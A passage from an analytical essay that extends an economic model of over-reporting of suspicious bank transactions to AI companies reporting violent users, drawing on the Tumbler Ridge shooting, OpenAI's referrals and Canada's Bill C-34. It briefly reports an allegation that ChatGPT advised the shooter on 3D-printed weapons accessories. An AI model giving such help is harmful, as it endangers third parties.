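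Even taken at face value, their conclusion does not conflict much with the inspection study, because by "crying wolf" they mean that needless reports increased, whereas Takáts's theory predicts that crying wolf makes enforcement worse. They also believe that missed reports fell and that deterrence was close to its maximum, and they judge the reform helpful overall.

The same team had earlier found benefits from reporting. In *Organized crime, suspicious transaction reporting and anti-money laundering regulation*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2020) studied Italian provinces from 2009 to 2013. They found that a 1% increase in reports relative to GDP reduced police reports of laundering by 0.31%, although over-reporting could slow the intelligence unit's screening, according to the summary in *What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023).

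The Italian findings could all be true. The reform may have encouraged some weak reports in 2009 and 2010, and inspectors may later have pushed banks that were reporting too little to file more useful reports.

### What would refute the theory

Takáts predicts that higher fines improve information up to F**, the top of the workable range, and worsen it beyond that point. A study that finds an improvement or a deterioration therefore tests the theory only if it also shows where the banks' fines initially stood relative to F**. Otherwise, a defender of the theory can explain either result by deciding afterwards that the fines must have been low or high.

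Gara and Pauselli (2020), in *Looking at 'Crying Wolf' from a Different Perspective*, tried to identify banks that report too little or too much. They estimated how many reports a bank should file from each province, given its business there, the local risk of laundering and the state of the economy, and looked for banks that filed far more or far fewer. The inspection study used an index of this kind as a control. Researchers could also use it to test whether pressure improves the reports of banks that file too little and dilutes those of banks that file too much.

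The index compares banks only with one another, which is a serious weakness. If every bank filed twice as many reports as investigators could use, that volume would become the model's baseline and the model would show no over-reporting.

A better test would first establish independently whether banks were already over-reporting. Analysts could examine a random sample of the transactions that banks had reviewed, without knowing which ones the banks had reported. Banks that reported many cases they considered very unlikely to be criminal, and left almost no crime unreported, would be good candidates for over-reporting. The authorities could then raise the expected penalty for some of these banks and leave it unchanged for the others.

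If the banks under greater pressure did not add weaker reports, Takáts would be wrong about how banks respond to fines. If they did add weaker reports but investigators caught just as much crime with the same staff, defensive filing would waste effort without destroying information. The second result seems quite possible, because investigators have more information than the bare flag in the model. Neither the American nor the Italian research is close to such an experiment.

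### How often investigators use the reports

Nazzari and Aziani (2025), in *From (Possible) Detection to Action*, tracked Italian reports from 2009 to 2021. On average, one report in 16 contributed relevant information to existing criminal proceedings, and one in 99 led to a new investigation. These ratios are approximate. Their earlier conference paper, with data ending in 2020, gave one in 19 for existing cases and one in 16 for existing and new cases together.

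About 88% of the new proceedings concerned offences other than money laundering, such as fraud, loansharking and tax evasion. If American reports are similar, Takáts's American evidence has a further problem, because a count of laundering prosecutions misses most of the cases that begin with reports.

The number of reports that Italy's financial police judged relevant rose from roughly 12,000 in 2012 to 28,000 in 2017. As a share of the reports they analysed, relevant reports fell from 71% to 19%, which looks like dilution, but the police may have been more selective in 2012. They analysed only 17,245 reports that year, about 28% of those they received, compared with 147,436 in 2017, including a backlog. If they started with the most promising reports, that alone would have made the 2012 share high.

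A different series fits the theory better. Between 2010 and 2014, the number of laundering investigations that began with a report fell from 143 to 66, even though the police opened more laundering investigations overall. Aziani and Nazzari thought banks might be crying wolf, but also that the police might have lacked the staff to keep up. More investigators or better software could solve a staffing problem without any change in fines. The number of reports has continued to grow, and Italy received a record 162,000 in 2025, according to Ursino's *That is why civil servants do not report possible offences*.

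American agencies usually publish a different ratio, the share of their cases that involve a report. According to the IRS (2026), nearly 80% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject who appeared in a SAR, but only about 10% began with one. FinCEN says SARs or currency transaction reports were linked to 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

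Investigators use a far smaller share of reports. In the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, about 20,000 SARs named a subject of an investigation that year, around 0.4% of the 4.8 million filed. Other agencies also use SARs, and some reports will become useful later, so the true share must be higher. But the gap between 0.4% and 38.8% shows how easily each side of the debate can find a figure that supports its view.

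The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. Suppose an agency has 100 cases and banks file 1,000 reports, 40 of which each concern a different case. Banks then increase their filings to 10,000, and 80 of the 100 cases now have a report.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases with a report, out of 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Share of cases with a report | 40% | 80% |
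| Share of reports that concern a case | 4% | 0.8% |

The agency can point out that reports now appear in twice as many of its cases, while banks can point out that investigators use a much smaller share of the reports they receive. Neither figure shows how many cases would have failed without the reports. The share of cases with a report is an especially misleading test of the crying wolf theory, because it would reach 100% if banks reported every customer, even though reports would then no longer help investigators tell suspicious customers from others.

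In FinCEN's latest survey of about 1,400 users of its data, 91% of those who searched its database found the results valuable, and 86% said the data had helped open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low and that it did not study how non-respondents might differ. The database also includes currency transaction reports, so the answers do not measure the value of SARs alone.

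The IRS also leads or takes part in teams in 94 federal judicial districts that regularly review the filings and assign promising leads to agencies. These teams seized assets worth $385.4 million in three years. Their work suggests that investigators can find useful reports among a very large number of filings, although it does not show how many they overlook.

### Transactions that nobody monitored

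Usage figures cover only the activity that firms reported, so they miss suspicious activity that a bank failed to look for. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy violations in a case involving transactions it had not monitored. It agreed to pay a record $1.8 billion to resolve the Justice Department's investigation. According to the IRS, whose agents worked on the case, flaws in the bank's compliance programme let more than $670 million of dirty money pass through its accounts from 2019 to 2023.

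Over the same period, annual SAR filings across the country rose by more than a third. A banking system can therefore produce many reports and still miss large-scale laundering. A single bank can do both if it files defensively on every alert its software raises but saves money by excluding whole types of transaction from the software. The intelligence unit might still rate that bank's reports as excellent, because the ratings don't cover transactions the bank never examined.

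In Takáts's model the bank decides about a single transaction, so it cannot over-report and under-report at once. A real bank can do both, because the expected penalty may be too high for ignoring an alert and too low for never generating one. The expected penalty for missing alerts may be low even when the eventual fine is enormous, if managers think that discovery is unlikely or many years away.

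Lower fines for all missed reports would reduce the pressure to file on every alert, but they would also make it cheaper to leave transactions unmonitored. Separate penalties for gaps in monitoring would avoid this.

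## Penalties on AI companies for missed misuse reports

Like banks, AI companies decide how closely to monitor their users and which suspicions to report. A misuse report tells an authority about a user who seems dangerous, such as someone who tells a chatbot that he plans to kill a neighbour. An incident report concerns a failure or dangerous act of the company's own model or systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has disclosed six cases of worrying behaviour by AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but it was vetoed (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*).

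Takáts's theory applies mainly to misuse reports, in which a company reports somebody else and loses little if that person turns out to be harmless. A company that files an incident report is reporting on itself and risks bad publicity or a lawsuit. It is therefore more likely to report too little than too much, so Becker's argument for heavy penalties is stronger for incident reports.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

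In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether to ban the account and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert anyone. In February 2026, the user killed eight people, six of them children.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers later that month (O'Leary, 2026). The company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. It had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, means and timing to a chatbot. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria. Some of the changes probably came before the shooting, since she dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago".

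Monitoring worked in June 2025, when software found the account and people reviewed it. OpenAI did not report the case to the police because it fell below the company's threshold for reporting. Monitoring later failed when the user opened a second account despite the ban. OpenAI found that account only after the shooter's name became public.

Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the shooter well, as the law professor Robert Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* Officers had made several mental-health calls to the home and had seized firearms, which the lawful owner petitioned to get back. A warning from OpenAI might have changed how the police saw these facts, or it might only have added to an already alarming file.

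The case may also fall under both types of report. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media investigation alleging that ChatGPT helped the shooter with 3D-printed weapons accessories. If it did, the user's questions called for a misuse report and ChatGPT's answers called for an incident report. A company in that position has a reason not to report the user, because the conversation is also evidence against its own product.

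### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is a little over two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI did not give an earlier figure, the number of referrals that led to an arrest, or the countries whose police received them. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support.

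One story was about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation. The other story was about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

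These two cases show that police act on some referrals, but not what share of referrals succeed. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. Without data on outcomes, readers can't tell whether 200 referrals a quarter reflect careful selection or a threshold that is still too high.

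### For and against a duty to report

Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. Diab opposes a similar duty for AI companies because it would push them to report ambiguous conversations. People use chatbots to get help with crime novels, act out video games and vent their anger, and even clinicians who know a patient's history struggle to predict violence. The police, already strained by digital evidence, would have to gather the missing context for every referral. He prefers that governments negotiate voluntary standards with AI companies, drawing on police and mental-health experts.

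His argument about context is weaker than it looks, because a company's report can be useful without establishing that a threat is real. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had only the conversations and the police had only the context. In 1996, FinCEN reasoned similarly about the fragments of evidence that banks held. This reasoning fails if the police receive so many fragments that they cannot check each against their files.

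The main argument for a duty to report is that each company now sets its own threshold and answers to nobody for choosing badly. OpenAI's revision of its threshold is evidence that the earlier one was too high. OpenAI may also spend too little on monitoring. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. A company gains little from detecting violence against strangers, so without outside pressure it will tend to monitor less than the public would want.

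AI companies already face some pressure to report, even without a legal duty to do so. Strickland (2026) reported in *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* that British Columbia was considering legal action against OpenAI for not notifying the police. In September the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A company that expects to be sued after an attack has the same reason to report defensively as one that expects a fine. The voluntary system Diab prefers would not remove this incentive unless companies that followed the standards also had some protection in court.

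### The incentive not to look

A legislature might try to limit the burden on companies by requiring them to report only the threats they find. De Mello Barreto warns that some companies would then choose not to monitor. In Takáts's model, a bank that does not monitor still risks a fine on every laundering transaction, and this risk makes monitoring worthwhile. If the law punishes only failures to report known threats, a company that finds none cannot be fined. No fine can then make monitoring worthwhile, and a larger fine makes it less attractive.

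American law takes this approach to child sexual abuse material. Online services must report the material they detect to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but they do not have to search for it. The lack of a duty to search has helped the law survive challenges under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Courts have reasoned that a company acts as a private party when it chooses to search. A law that required AI companies to scan every conversation could not be defended on that ground.

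Companies can also make it difficult to monitor what their users do. WhatsApp encrypts messages by default, so its owner, Meta, cannot detect abuse material in them. De Mello Barreto suggests that AI companies could similarly move their models onto users' devices, or develop ways to compute on encrypted data.

Some companies look for misuse anyway. OpenAI searches for child abuse material, and in November 2026 it released a new detection tool, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. But how companies handle such material is weak evidence of how they would handle threats. They can report images with much less guesswork, because an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent conversation is usually legal and matters only because it may predict violence.

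The number of reports AI companies file is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's total for child-safety reports in the first half of 2025 includes supplementary reports, and the company said it may submit several reports about one user or one piece of content. A law that required AI companies to publish only the number of misuse reports would produce figures with the same problem.

Record-keeping is a possible compromise. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to keep records as well as file reports. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records. De Mello Barreto thinks AI companies could keep records of specific high-risk patterns on similar terms. But he cautions that chatbot conversations reveal more than bank statements do, and that courts have become more protective of digital data since 1974.

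### How far the comparison with banks holds

Takáts's example assumed that one transaction in ten was criminal. A far smaller share of chatbot users are planning to kill. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning to kill, and its software classifies 99% of people correctly. It will flag 99 of the dangerous users and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flagged user in 10,000 is dangerous. If the company reported every flag, it would overwhelm the police, so human reviewers would first have to discard nearly all the flags.

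The lack of context that worries Diab makes the signal less precise, which makes a workable fine harder to find. If the signal in the original example is right 80% of the time instead of 90%, a workable range of fines exists only if monitoring costs at most 2.7 times as much as filing, down from 7.2 times.

Automation undermines Takáts's assumption that a firm can report only what it has monitored. An AI company could have software forward every conversation to the police unread. In the original example, this would cost the company 1 per user, whereas selective reporting costs at least 1.18 even before any fines. The company would therefore either ignore its users or report them all, whatever the fine. AUSTRAC's warning about AI-written bank reports suggests that this danger is plausible. Requiring a trained person to read each conversation before the company reports it would restore Takáts's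 assumption.

What a bank knew is hard to verify later, but an AI company can keep the conversation, the software's flag and the reviewer's reasons, so a regulator can examine much the same evidence the company saw. The regulator could then punish a company for dismissing an explicit plan but not for misreading an innocent-looking remark. Hindsight would still bias the judgement, because a violent story looks more like a warning once its writer has killed someone. A regulator could reduce this bias by having assessors judge the case alongside similar ones, without telling them which user went on to attack.

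Misuse reports can also carry more information than the flag alone in the model. If the police receive the whole conversation, they can use software to put the most alarming cases first, and extra reports will do less to obscure the serious ones. Like the company's own software, it would have few dangerous users to find, although the police could combine its results with their records. It would also need both sides of the conversation, because a user's question about poisons may look sinister until the reply shows that the user and the AI were working on a detective story.

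The greatest difference may be the harm to people whom companies wrongly report. A bank customer usually never hears of a needless report, but a report of planned violence can bring armed police to someone's door or put an innocent person in custody. Diab adds that people will stop using chatbots to work through difficult emotions if they think anything they type could lead to a police report. They may also move to services that monitor less, so companies would lose evidence they need for reporting. These harms justify a higher reporting threshold than the model implies, even if the police can process every report.

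### Rare dangers and certain discovery

Takáts did not apply his model to AI companies. The figures below extend his formulas to them using illustrative numbers, with fines in the same arbitrary units as his example.

| Example | F* | F** |
|---|---|---|
| Original (α = 0.1, ρh = 160) | 1,344 | 8,405 |
| Danger ten times rarer and ten times as harmful (α = 0.01, ρh = 1,600) | 13,727 | 99,458 |
| Original, but every missed case comes to light (I₀ = 1) | 13 | 82 |
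| Rarer and more harmful, and every missed case comes to light | 123 | 892 |

In this example, fines are less likely to cause crying wolf when the harm is murder than when it is money laundering. Murder's greater harm lowers F**, but its rarity outweighs this, and F** rises almost twelvefold. In the formula F** = 2kc/(β₀²ρh), harm (h) appears once, while the chance that an unreported user is dangerous (β₀) is squared. It is squared because a lower chance makes the company less likely to have missed anyone and also gives the government less reason to check. Harm would have to be about 118 times the original, instead of ten times, to bring F** back to its old level.

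However, crying wolf does more damage when the danger is rare. With selective reporting, the government catches 60% of dangerous users in the second example, compared with 36% of laundering in the original. If the company reports everyone, both figures fall to 8%.

The chance that a missed case is discovered makes a bigger difference. A bank's missed report usually stays hidden unless the government investigates, and in the original example the chance of discovery is only about 1%. A missed report is more likely to be discovered after a mass shooting, because the police identify the attacker and they or the company search for the attacker's accounts, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge. If discovery is certain, the fines that work are about 100 times smaller, ranging from 13 to 82. A fine copied from banking law could then be far too high.

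If a report costs $100 and a missed attacker would certainly cost the company $10 million, the company saves money on average by reporting any user whose chance of turning violent exceeds one in 100,000. The real threshold would be higher, because not every dangerous user attacks and the company may escape blame for some who do, but it could still be low enough that the company reports many people who are merely angry.

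### What the law could punish

| What the law punishes | Likely response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each missed report | Report anyone who might attack | Many needless reports |
| Unreasonable procedures | Invest in detection, trained reviewers and records | The regulator must decide what is reasonable |
| Failure to disclose criteria and results | Publish a rule that outsiders can criticise | A company can disclose a bad rule and keep it |

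Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act combines the last two approaches. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers large chatbot services as well as social media. Clause 17 would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the national police about a risk of death or serious injury. The bill itself does not require chatbot operators to notify the police, but clause 52 allows regulations to add measures for users who express an intention to kill.

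Under clause 12, nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. But clause 51 requires a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A company can hardly do this without software that recognises such statements, so the bill requires some monitoring of each conversation as it happens. This weakens a company's incentive not to look for harmful content.

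Under clause 58, companies would have to give the Commission any criteria they use for notifying the police, the number of notifications and the circumstances of each. The public version would leave out the circumstances. Clause 25 requires companies to keep the records needed to check their compliance, and inspectors could demand them. These powers would let the Commission compare a company's decisions with its stated criteria, but the phrase "if any" in clause 58 means a company without criteria could report that it has none.

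Clause 88 sets the maximum penalty for a violation at $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Clause 100 excuses a company that proves it exercised due diligence. As drafted, the penalty would apply to failures such as having no crisis measures or withholding information, so one missed attacker would not by itself lead to a fine. If regulations made notification compulsory, the due diligence defence would matter much more. Without that defence, the one-in-100,000 calculation above would fairly describe the company's incentives.

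A due diligence defence works better than the safe harbour Takáts proposed, because a company would have to keep monitoring to preserve it. But companies might come to see a large number of reports as proof of diligence, particularly if the Commission compared their notification counts. Some American bank examiners reportedly made a similar mistake with SARs. The Commission could discourage companies from thinking this way by asking what happened to a sample of reports and by reviewing cases that companies decided not to report. The Italian inspections, which increased reporting without clearly lowering its quality, give some reason to think such supervision can work.

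The bill is not yet law. As of 5 December 2026, the Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that the government estimates the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules.

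### Triage, fees and audits

Some commentators propose that companies send misuse reports to an independent body of threat-assessment specialists, which would decide what to pass to the police. NCMEC reviews child abuse reports before forwarding them, and Canada's financial intelligence unit does the same for banks' reports. Diab objects that such a body would still work from fragments of conversation. But it could combine fragments from several companies, which would help with users who move to another service after a ban, and it could tell companies which reports had been useful. A triage body would protect the police from a flood of reports, but it wouldn't give companies a reason to send fewer. They might even send more if reporting to specialists seemed less drastic than calling the police.

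A fee for each report would give AI companies a reason not to over-report, but it would be hard to defend charging a company for a warning that saved a life. Because the conversations are saved, auditors could instead review a random sample of reports and penalise only those for which the company had almost no grounds. They would judge each report by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the user proved harmless.

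In the original example with certain discovery, if auditors identified every report made on a low signal and charged the company 1 for each, the upper limit on fines would double from 82 to 164, while the lower limit would stay at 13. A fee of 1 on every report would also raise the upper limit to 164, but it would raise the lower limit to about 15. Real auditors would miss some weak reports and penalise some reasonable ones, so companies would need clear guidance on what counts as adequate grounds for a report. Otherwise they might not report the borderline cases, such as the June 2025 account, that the duty was meant to bring to the police.
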